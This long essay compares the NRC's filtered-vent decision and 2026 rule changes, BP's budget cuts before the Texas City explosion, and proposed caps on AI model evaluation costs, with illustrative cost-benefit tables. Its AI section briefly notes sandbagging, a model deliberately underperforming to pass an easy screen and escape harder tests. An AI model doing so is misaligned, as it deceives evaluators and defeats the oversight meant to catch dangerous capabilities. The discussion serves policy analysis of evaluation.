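A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Some American boiling-water reactors have early containment types called Mark I and Mark II. In a severe accident, steam and hydrogen can build up inside the containment until the pressure threatens to break it open. The NRC's chairwoman told a meeting in January 2013 that Fukushima had shown how serious these problems could be.

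Opening a vent relieves the pressure by letting gas out, but radioactive material escapes with it. A filter, typically a tank of water that the gas bubbles through, catches much of this material before the gas reaches the open air. The operator can then protect the containment while contaminating less of the surrounding land.

The NRC had already ordered more reliable vents in 2012, but they did not have to keep working after the fuel had begun to melt. In November 2012 its staff sent the commissioners a paper, NRC's *SECY-12-0157* (2012), with four options:

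1. make no change beyond the 2012 order
2. require vents that would still work in a severe accident
3. require vents with filters
4. let operators develop their own strategies for confining radioactive material, after more research

The staff recommended filters. The dollar benefits alone did not justify the cost, so the staff relied on what the NRC's briefing slides called "the combination of quantitative and qualitative factors". One qualitative factor was defence in depth, the principle of having several barriers so that the public is still protected if one fails. The staff thought this type of containment was vulnerable and that severe accidents were too uncertain for the estimates to be reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* also quotes the staff's view that filters offered the most regulatory certainty and the quickest implementation.

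Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Speed and certainty favour a filter over years of research, but they don't show that either is worth the money. Uncertainty about accidents is a reason for sensitivity analysis. Defence in depth is the hardest to quantify, because a filter can help whatever caused the accident, including something no analyst thought of. But a lot of other equipment would also add a layer of defence, and the principle sets no limit on how much of it the NRC should require.

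### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Power Magazine reported that the NRC had estimated that a filtered vent would cost up to $15m, while others estimated $30m or more for the equipment. The following example uses invented accident figures to show how much each assumption matters.

Suppose a reactor has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident in which the operator would use the vent. The expected number of such accidents over its remaining life is 0.0005. In such an accident, a filter would reduce the public's radiation dose by 500,000 person-rem, preventing about 290 cancer deaths on the NRC's current risk estimate. It would also avoid $2bn in clean-up costs and lost land.

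At $2,000 per person-rem, the avoided dose is worth $1bn per accident, and multiplying by 0.0005 gives an expected benefit of $0.5m. Avoiding clean-up and the loss of land adds $1m. The total is $1.5m, so a $15m filter costs ten times its benefit.

The table shows how many times its benefit the filter would cost under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of an accident | Land and clean-up costs avoided per accident | Cost divided by benefit at $2,000 per person-rem | Cost divided by benefit at $5,200 per person-rem |
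|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $2bn | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $20bn | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2bn | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20bn | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The price of a person-rem affects these results least. Raising it to $5,200 still leaves the filter far too expensive in the first row and barely changes the result in the second, where land accounts for about 95 per cent of the benefit. But if accidents are ten times as likely as the analyst thought, the filter breaks even at the old price per person-rem.

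The results also depend on the filter's cost and the discount rate. A $30m filter would double every figure in the table, so it would fail the test in the third row at either price of radiation. Discounting the benefits at 7 per cent over the 25 years would slightly more than double the figures. An analyst who wanted a particular answer would have many ways to get it without changing the price of radiation.

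Critics focused on the accident frequency. Pilgrim Watch, a group that campaigned over the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts, supported filters because it considered the available risk models inadequate. That concern is fair, but in the first row of the example the models would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the error to matter. A smaller error could matter if the accident would also contaminate a lot of valuable land.

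The NRC was also discussing how to treat contaminated land. At a 2012 meeting of its advisory committee on reactor safety about filtered vents, staff also presented a separate paper on the economic consequences of accidents, according to an NRC transcript. Read strictly, the backfit rule makes land losses hard to count. Avoiding them can help justify a filter's cost, but the rule also requires a substantial increase in the protection of health, safety or security, and losing the use of land does not in itself harm anyone's health. If prompt evacuation kept doses low, a filter could prevent enormous property losses and still have trouble meeting that requirement.

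### The industry's alternative

The industry's lawyers denied that it had opposed filters, as Power Magazine reported. Operators wanted a performance-based rule, under which the NRC would set a goal for reducing releases and each plant would choose how to meet it. Industry researchers had studied ways to do this, which could include spraying or flooding the containment with water to trap radioactive material. If equipment already at the plant could trap most of what a filter would, a $15m filter would add much less benefit.

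The NRC's advisory committee also preferred this approach. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012) reports that the staff accepted that it would work but thought it would take too long. A follow-up NRC document records that, after the January meeting, the commissioners asked why the approach would address fewer accident scenarios than a filter. Pilgrim Watch called it a "do nothing now" option.

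Doug True, an engineering consultant who later joined the industry's trade association, argued that the main problem at Fukushima had been getting the vents open. The delay had led to hydrogen explosions. If he was right, a vent that opens reliably would provide much of the benefit, and a filter would have to justify its cost by the benefit that remained. Britain's full train protection system faced the same test once a cheaper system was available.

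But True also blamed part of the delay on slow decisions to open the vents, which supports the case for filters. An operator who knows that venting will contaminate the neighbourhood has a good reason to hesitate. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, warned that the lack of filters could constrain operators in an accident. A filter might therefore help prevent explosions as well as clean the gas, but a calculation that assumes the operator vents on time may leave out this benefit.

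### The votes and the order

In March 2013 the commissioners voted against ordering filters, 4–1 by Beyond Nuclear's count. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC, supported the order, and Kristine Svinicki opposed it. William Ostendorff, William Magwood and George Apostolakis preferred to pursue filtering through the slower process of making a new rule. Common Dreams' *nuclear regulator majority vote disregards agency staff safety recommendation* (2013) gave the result as 3–2, apparently counting Ostendorff on Macfarlane's side because he favoured filtering in principle.

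The NRC instead ordered operators to upgrade their vents to work in a severe accident. Beyond Nuclear (2014) saw this as protecting a struggling industry at the public's expense. But by the group's own count, four of the five commissioners had supported some form of filtering. The commissioners disagreed mostly about how and how soon to require it, so the vote was not simply a finding that filters cost too much.

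The slower process did not produce a filter requirement. According to the campaign group TMIA, the staff later said that the proposed rulemaking was "not necessary". For the reactors' neighbours, postponing the filters had much the same result as refusing them, because the upgraded vents would still release the radioactive material that a filter would catch.

Regulators in several European countries had already required filters, and Beyond Nuclear said that most European reactors had had them for years. This shows that filters were practical, but not that they would pass the American test, because risk, nearby population and land value differ between sites. European practice would probably have carried more weight under the British presumption in favour of good practice. The backfit rule has no such presumption, so the NRC had to make the case for filters from the beginning.

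### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and, in Section 5(b), to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the standard of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). American regulators had used ALARA for about 50 years. It requires operators to keep reducing doses below the legal limits where this is reasonable, much like the British duty to reduce risk.

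The NRC published its response on 15 July 2026. It proposed to drop ALARA but keep the linear model, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It rejected a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, because the scientific evidence did not support one. The main dose limits would stay the same, including 100 millirem (1 mSv) a year for the public. Operators would have to take specific precautions, such as training workers and measuring their doses, as expected doses rose towards the limits.

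According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC argues that under ALARA nobody knew how much dose reduction was enough, enforcement was subjective, and operators spent money without achieving meaningful safety benefits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal made the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied, in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), that the public and workers could receive higher doses just to save the industry money.

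Dropping ALARA is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own price for radiation dose. Suppose 200 workers each receive half a rem a year, or 100 person-rem. At $5,200 per person-rem, that dose does $520,000 of harm a year. Shielding that cost $50,000 and halved the dose would prevent $260,000 of harm in its first year. ALARA requires the operator to fit the shielding, but under the proposal an operator that met the dose limits and the other requirements could leave it out.

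A ratio test would have addressed the NRC's complaint about wasteful spending more directly. The NRC could have let operators refuse any dose reduction that cost more than, say, $5,200 per person-rem, while still requiring the cheaper ones. Instead it proposed to rely on the dose limits, so an operator already below them would not have to make even a very cheap change just to lower the dose further.

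In practice operators may keep doses low anyway. WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports the NRC's argument that work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, because operators must restrict access and do more surveys. Doug True, now at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that plants would continue to reduce doses. The delays give operators a financial reason to limit workers' doses, but they have less reason to limit the doses of people outside the plant, because those doses don't slow maintenance.

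The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August and planned to make it final within months. The Energy Department, which is separate from the NRC, has already stopped using ALARA, according to WTOP News.

#### Changes to backfitting

The executive order also told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is underway. The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would set new thresholds for changes to reactors based on designs it has already approved. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the rule would stop the NRC from altering a certified design merely to increase standardization. There is a reasonable case for limiting design changes, since changing a half-built reactor can be very expensive,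 but so can correcting a mistake after the reactor has opened.

The NRC estimated that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86bn, or $802m discounted at 7 per cent. Nieh hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

A separate proposal from September 2026 covers existing plants. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), its aims include updating how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for them, which is the subject of the backfit rule. The public would have 30 days to comment after formal publication. In November the NRC completed one part of the overhaul, a rule on contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). That rule sets deadlines and procedures and does not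 change the cost test.

Under the order, the NRC has also proposed letting a requirement expire that has, since 2009, made designers of new reactors assess whether a reactor could survive the crash of a large airliner. According to the American Nuclear Society's report *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC explained that it had never quantified the rule's benefits and had now concluded that they would not justify the cost for future reactors. The lack of a calculation thus became part of the case for removing a protection, whereas in 2012 NRC staff had treated the limits of their calculations as a reason to add a filter.

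## Budget cuts at the Texas City refinery

The NRC must analyse a safety measure's costs and benefits before requiring it, but a company can cut its own budget by a set percentage without any such analysis. In 1999 the oil company BP ordered its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25 per cent, and in late 2004 it asked its refinery at Texas City, near Houston, to cut another 25 per cent from the next year's budget. Managers there then had to decide what to leave out to meet the target. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

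### The explosion

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet and showed the level falling as the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

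Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran down to the relief valves, where the pressure tripled. The valves opened for six minutes and released the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency discharges, with a stack open to the air. The drum was too small, so liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which the engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. Financial losses exceeded $1.5bn.

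A flare system would have held the liquid in a larger drum and burned off the gas. The Board thought this would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

### What the owners cut

Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, and it had been cutting for years by then.

| Spending | Period | Fall |
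|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84 per cent |
| All fixed costs | 1992–1999 | 52 per cent |
| All maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41 per cent |
| Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | 45 per cent |
| Training department, shared with nearby BP sites | 1998–2004 | 50 per cent |

BP's 1999 order gave refineries until 2001 to cut their fixed costs by 25 per cent. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 per cent in the first year. The head of one BP refinery considered the target unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to meet it in full.

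Texas City cut inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings. It also merged two control-room jobs into one. By 2005 a single operator was watching three units. BP assessed this as 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift when everything was running normally. On the day of the explosion the operator also had to manage a startup, and he had worked 29 days in a row. The training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The department had asked for simulators on which operators could practise emergencies, and its head later said that cost had been the main obstacle.

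The refinery's manager objected to the budget cut for 2005 and got less than half of the money restored. Texas City made a profit of over $1bn in 2004, so BP could have afforded to spend more.

Maintenance spending did rise by 33 per cent in 2003–04, and Texas City was already spending more on maintenance than similar refineries. But much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and the refinery still ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for keeping its equipment available. High maintenance spending can therefore result from earlier neglect.

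### The drum that nobody replaced

In 1991, Amoco's planners proposed getting rid of open blowdown stacks, but the company decided not to budget for this because no regulation seemed likely to require it. In 1993 it rejected a $400m project to replace the stacks and install new sewers. In 1997 it replaced the worn-out drum with a similar one, although in the Board's view the company's own safety standard required a flare at that point.

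In 2002 BP was building a flare for a neighbouring unit, and its engineers asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this drum too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Later that year another project considered a flare for the drum, but the team lacked an up-to-date study of the relief valves because budget cuts had delayed it. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6m to $89m, managers limited its aim to meeting a pollution limit and cancelled the work on this unit.

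The two large projects failed partly because each bundled many measures together. A manager could reject $400m of stacks and sewers without deciding whether a single flare connection was worth its cost.

Suppose, for a rough ratio test, that the connection would have cost $5m and lasted 20 years. At the current American value of a statistical life, $14.2m, the 15 deaths come to $213m, and the financial losses bring the total to about $1.7bn. The connection would then have been worth its cost if it prevented an accident with a yearly chance of at least about 1 in 7,000. If the accident had been only a tenth as bad, the break-even chance would have been about 1 in 700. The drum was involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, including two fires, so both figures seem plausible.

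However, the refinery's safety reviews had never treated overfilling the tower as a credible cause of liquid escaping from the drum. An analyst who relied on them would have estimated the benefit at close to zero, much as British Rail left the largest collisions out of its estimate for automatic train protection. A ratio test would have helped here only by requiring somebody to write down a probability, which a colleague who knew about the eight incidents could have challenged.

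### The warnings and the injury rate

In 2002 a study for BP found more than 80 leaks of flammable material at Texas City in two years and warned of a major accident. It recommended $235m more for maintenance, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities, not for process units like the one that exploded. A second study attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. Two months after the first study, BP's vice president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode".

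A broader count of leaks had risen from 399 to 607 a year by 2004, when three workers died at the refinery. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported exceptional fear of catastrophe among them. The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

Yet the rate of personal injuries was about a third of the industry average. At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) was acceptable. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the panel's statement.

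The injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP employed about 1,800 people at Texas City. If one in a hundred were injured each year, there would be 18 injuries, enough for managers to notice a trend. If neglect then raised the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there would still be no explosion in 99 years out of 100, and the injury record in those years would look the same as before. For an accident as costly as the one in 2005, the neglect would add about $15m a year in expected harm. The accounts would show the savings from the first year but not this expected harm.

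The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a long period without a major accident can make people complacent. BP had better indicators than the absence of explosions, such as the number of leaks and the share of safety actions that staff completed on time, but it gave managers little reason to care about them. Cost targets determined half of the refinery's bonus. Safety determined a tenth, based only on the injury rate. On-time completion fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, after BP dropped it from the bonus formula.

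### How much the cuts explain

The spending figures come mostly from BP's own documents and are solid. There is also solid evidence that cost influenced particular decisions, such as the smaller flare pipe and the lack of simulators. It is an inference that these decisions caused the explosion, and the inference is stronger for some decisions than for others.

The case for blaming budget cuts is strongest for the flare, which would have dealt with the liquid whatever mistakes came before. It is weaker for staffing, because a second operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower and none was leaving, but the gauge would have misled that operator too. It is weakest for the faulty gauge and the trailers. Managers knew the gauge was faulty but put off repairing it until after the startup, and the contractors had no need to be so close to the unit. Fixing one gauge and moving some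 trailers would have cost little for a refinery that made $1bn a year.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed inadequate resources as one of several root causes. It did not estimate how much the cuts had raised the chance of an explosion.

BP accepted that the accident was preventable and said its own findings were generally consistent with the Board's (Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). But it rejected the argument about budget cuts. A spokesman pointed out that BP's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes (EHS Today's *CSB*), and after the final report the company expressed "strong disagreement" with many of the findings (NBC News' *BP refinery probe cites poor OSHA oversight*). BP had an obvious interest in rejecting the argument, but what counts as a root cause does depend on how far back an investigator goes. For example,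 poor supervision in the control room may itself result from a staffing cut.

There are other explanations that have little to do with money:

- **Supervision.** The supervisor left during the morning, and nobody with experience of the unit took his place.
- **Learning.** BP and Amoco never properly investigated most of the earlier incidents with the drum.
- **Turnover.** The refinery had nine managers from 1997 onwards, five of them between 2001 and 2003.
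- **Regulation.** The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, collected only $77,860 in fines from the site in the 20 years before the explosion.

A bigger budget alone would not have fixed any of these problems. But they don't rule out the Board's explanation, since lack of money can explain the state of the equipment even if bad management explains the response to the warnings. Both probably mattered, but the evidence can't show how much each contributed.

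### What a uniform cut leaves out

Unlike a ratio test, a uniform 25 per cent cut does not assess proportionality at all, because managers need to know only last year's total to make it.

Suppose a refinery spends $10m a year on inspections, which prevent $3 of expected harm per dollar, and $10m on another programme, which prevents 50 cents per dollar. If the benefits fall in proportion to the spending, cutting both by a quarter saves $5m and gives up $8.75m of protection. Taking the $5m from the weaker programme alone gives up only $2.5m.

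Managers on a fixed budget can avoid this by ranking the measures before deciding what to drop. Consultants thought that a fixed budget encouraged efficient regulation at Sellafield, but an outside inspector helped set the priorities there. At Texas City, BP did not formally review how its cuts would affect safety before making them. It already required such reviews for changes to equipment and staffing, and the Board recommended that OSHA extend the legal requirement for them to policy changes such as budget cuts. By 2025, 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from the investigation were closed, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists.

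### Drift towards an accident

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, published a general account of how cost pressure leads to accidents. He described work as having three limits. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both responses push the work towards the third limit, which is the hardest to see.

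Extra layers of protection can hide danger. If one of a plant's three safeguards stops working, there is usually no accident, so the people who neglected it get no warning. They may also be relying on safeguards that other people are neglecting.

In the five years before the explosion at Texas City, the liquid in the tower rose beyond the range of the gauge in over three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. None of these startups ended in disaster, so overfilling came to seem normal.

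"Drift" describes the budget cuts less well. A 23 per cent reduction in one year was not gradual, and many people at the refinery saw the danger and wrote it down. The word also understates the responsibility of managers who had read the warnings.

Most of the evidence for Rasmussen's account comes from case studies of past accidents. Vicente and Christoffersen tested it in 2006 against the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, and found that it fitted the events. But almost every firm tries to save money, so researchers can explain almost any accident afterwards as the result of drift, and they rarely study firms that cut costs and had no accident. A better test would follow many plants over several years and check whether leaks and overdue inspections increase more where the pressure on costs is greater. A company can use case studies to help decide what to watch when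 it cuts a budget, but not to work out how large a cut is safe.

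## Limits on the cost of evaluating AI models

The level gauge at Texas City could not show the operators how high the liquid had risen. An evaluation of an AI model can have a similar defect if the developer caps its cost. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help somebody make a biological weapon. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have stopped too early to see it.

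### What an evaluation costs and what it buys

Staff account for most of the cost of evaluating AI models. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced models, would need up to $84m a year to do everything the government has asked of it. Its current budget is about $15m. Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6m, enough for about 70 technical staff at $350,000 each. Running evaluations and following AI progress would take another $13.7m. Computation would add only 8 per cent to the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6m.

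Running even an existing test is slow. Evaluators try different tools and software around the model to get the best performance from it. Then, according to IFP, they review hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed only because a question was flawed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) also considers CAISI more limited by a shortage of experts than by computation.

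Some burdens of evaluation are hard to express in money, so a ceiling in dollars would not cover them. Evaluators may need a version of the model without its safeguards, or access to its internal workings, and each extra person with access increases the risk that the model leaks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors get access in proportion to how much assurance they have to give. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible.

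An evaluation gives the developer information, whose value depends on whether it can change a decision. If the developer would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the result, the evaluation prevents no harm.

### A cheap test and a thorough one

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability. Finding it before release would avoid $500m of harm, after allowing for the cost of fixing the model. The developer can choose between two tests.

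| Test | Chance of catching the capability | Expected harm avoided | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 60 per cent | $15m | $14m |
| $6m | 90 per cent | $22.5m | $16.5m |

The thorough test costs $5m more than the cheap one and avoids $7.5m more of expected harm, so a ratio test with a factor of 1 would require it. But if the model cost $100m to train, a cap of 2 per cent of the training cost would limit spending on tests to $2m, and the developer could stop at the cheap test. The developer would save $5m, and the rest of the world would bear an extra $7.5m of expected harm.

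These figures leave out false alarms and delay, which can reverse the result. A thorough test may raise more false alarms because it gives the model more chances to do something that looks dangerous. Suppose it wrongly flags 8 per cent of safe models, against 2 per cent for the cheap test, and each false alarm costs $20m in extra work and lost sales. Since 95 per cent of such models are safe, the extra false alarms cost $1.14m on average (0.95 × 0.06 × $20m). If the thorough test also takes 20 business days longer, and each day's delay costs $100,000, the delay adds $2m.

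| What the comparison includes | Extra harm avoided | Extra cost | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | $7.5m | $5m | Thorough |
| Price and false alarms | $7.5m | $6.14m | Thorough |
| Price, false alarms and delay | $7.5m | $8.14m | Cheap |
| The same, but with $1bn of harm at stake | $15m | $8.14m | Thorough |
| Price only, with a 2 per cent chance of the capability | $3m | $5m | Cheap |

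When false alarms are included, the thorough test is the better choice only if a day's delay costs less than $68,000. Developers of leading models would probably put the cost of a day's delay far higher, although the harm at stake may be higher too. They can reduce the delay by testing while they do other release work, and only the days that the test adds should count, as with shutdowns of British reactors. Rivals gain some of the sales that a developer loses during a delay, so society loses less than the developer does.

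The calculation depends on a 5 per cent figure that nobody can look up. It also assumes that the developer acts on every warning. If the developer acted on only half, the thorough test's extra benefit would fall to $3.75m, less than its extra price. A ratio test could then excuse a reckless developer from careful testing on the grounds that it ignores warnings. A regulator should therefore do the calculation as if the developer took the results seriously.

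### Two per cent of what?

The cap in this example is a percentage of training cost. A developer could argue for other bases, each of which would give a different limit. The figures are invented.

| Base | Size | 2 per cent limit | How a developer could shrink the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $100m | $2m | Move work into earlier runs or into other models |
| Whole project | $300m | $6m | Charge shared research to a different project |
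| One year's revenue from the model | $2bn | $40m | Give the model away, or sell it through another company |

The developer may skip the $6m test if the base is the cost of the final training run, but not if it is the cost of the whole project. Revenue is a particularly awkward base because a new model has none before release, when the evaluation matters most. A model that a company keeps for its own use may never earn any, however capable it is.

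Leaving out some development costs can make an expensive model look cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that directly developing its V3 model had cost less than $6m. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. A cap of 2 per cent of $6m would be $120,000, enough to employ one CAISI expert for about four months.

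Casper and colleagues wrote about laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computation. Such laws give a developer a reason to understate a model's cost. A cap that limited testing to a share of that cost would add another, because a lower reported cost would also lower the limit on testing. Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything that went into the model, including discarded versions and data preparation, and requiring developers to give auditors an itemised account. Some cases would still be unclear, such as basic research that a company uses in several later models.

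One proposal would let developers exclude from a model's cost any work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that the law does not discourage that work. A share cap would instead tempt developers to describe ordinary work as safety work. If the limit is $2m and the developer labels $1.5m of routine performance testing as safety evaluation, only $500,000 remains for looking for dangerous abilities. An auditor would have to check both the base used to calculate the cap and the spending the developer counts towards it.

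Using training cost as a base has some merit because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, which is why lawmakers use it to decide whom to regulate. But it is only a rough guide because, as Casper and colleagues note, a modest amount of further training can substantially change what an already capable model can do. A company that spent $1m adapting such a model would have a testing limit of $20,000.

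### Proportionality in European law

Under European law, an evaluation must be proportionate, a standard that does not depend on what the model cost to train. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, held workshops on what this means in practice. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) presents the findings. Several of these researchers work for the Commission but wrote in a personal capacity.

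Under the principle of proportionality, a regulator may impose only requirements that are suitable, necessary and balanced. The regulator has to justify each requirement, as under the American backfit rule, although European courts allow it some discretion over complex technical judgements.

A **suitable** evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

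- It is realistic, so a hacking test would include things like incomplete information and human factors.
- It is sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, which a test that every model passes, or every model fails, is not.
- It is specific to the risk in question.
- It follows the standards of measurement science.

An evaluation is **necessary** if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes the work of developing and running the evaluation and how much it intrudes on the developer's business, such as by disrupting a model already in use.

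Suppose one test costs $50,000 and catches 40 per cent of dangerous models, a second costs $300,000 and catches 70 per cent, a third costs $400,000 and catches 65 per cent, and a fourth costs $1m and catches 80 per cent. The third test is unnecessary, because the second costs less and catches more. Each of the other three is necessary in this sense, because no cheaper test catches as many dangerous models. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier.

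A single percentage oversimplifies how much tests reveal about a model. One test may reveal more about whether a model can find a software flaw, and another about whether it can exploit the flaw. Results also vary with details such as how many times the evaluator runs each test. Mougan and colleagues think that researchers need several measures of information and that someone will still have to judge which differences matter.

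**Balancing** means choosing a point on the frontier. An evaluation fails at this step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, which resembles the test of gross disproportion. The regulator considers the latest estimate of the model's risk and how confident it can be in that estimate. It may also consider the developer's size and capacity, and whether the developer caused its own difficulties.

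It is questionable whether a limit on evaluation costs should take the developer's size into account. A small company may well struggle to pay for a $1m test, but its model could do as much harm as an identical one from a large company. ONR makes no allowance for a nuclear operator's small size. The case for leniency towards small companies is stronger for paperwork than for tests, and a public body could pay for their tests.

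#### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with one kind of attack, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Work on short pieces of code that contain planted flaws | Low, with a simple setup |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to an expert's | Higher, because it needs several systems |
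| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from a larger and more varied collection | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval makes the task easier than a real attack by pointing the model towards the flaw. If a model still fails, it probably couldn't carry out a real attack, but success doesn't show that it could. BountyBench helps evaluators see where in an attack the model goes wrong. CyberGym covers more examples of the same task, so its results are statistically more reliable. According to Mougan and colleagues, each test can provide some level of information more cheaply than the other two, so all three are on the frontier.

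They give no prices and no measurements of information for any of the three, so a regulator could not use the comparison to decide whether CyberGym is worth its extra cost and, for now, would have to rely on judgement. They describe weighing information against burden as an unsolved problem, and ask researchers to work out how much information a suitable test must provide, when two tests count as equally effective, and how to make tests less burdensome without losing information.

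#### Starting with the easy test

The most practical suggestion in the *Science* article is to test in tiers. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if the model did well on it or other signs pointed to higher risk. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate.

Whether this saves money depends on how often the first test misses dangerous models. In the earlier example, the $1m test misses 40 per cent of them, so passing it is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose instead that a $1m screen flags 98 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones, and the developer runs the $6m test only on flagged models. The screen would flag about a third of all models, so testing would cost $3m per model on average. If the two tests miss models independently, together they would catch 88 per cent of dangerous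 models, nearly as many as running the $6m test on every model, at half the cost.

The 2 per cent cap would limit spending to $2m, which would cover the screen but not the $6m follow-up test. A flagged model has about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the follow-up test would avoid about $66m of expected harm. Without the test, the developer could hold back every flagged model, but about 85 per cent of them would be safe.

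Tiered testing also relies on the model performing as well as it can. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail an easy screen and so avoid the harder test.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do something harmful. The duty has applied since August 2025 to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk.

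Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, though this is not the only way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers these models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Developers who sign the Code promise their evaluation teams "adequate" computing budgets, staff and engineering support. The computing budget must allow for long, parallel and repeated runs. Teams must also have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Senior management must check whether the people responsible for risk have enough money, staff, computing power and information.

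Neither the Act's evaluation duty nor the Code's clauses on resources set a cost ceiling, whether as a percentage or a sum of money. Mougan and colleagues don't propose one either. The Code instead ties effort to risk. It generally calls for state-of-the-art methods, but allows a simpler method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

Several provisions keep the cost down. During development, signatories may use lighter tests that don't have to meet the full standard, and they choose when to run them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an American non-profit that tests AI models, suggests running one each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. The full assessment comes before release and, for a company's most capable models, normally every six months after that. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation if the model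 is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

The Code gives smaller companies simpler ways to comply. They may write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. Most of the concessions the Code spells out concern reporting and management, and it is better to relax those requirements than the testing requirements.

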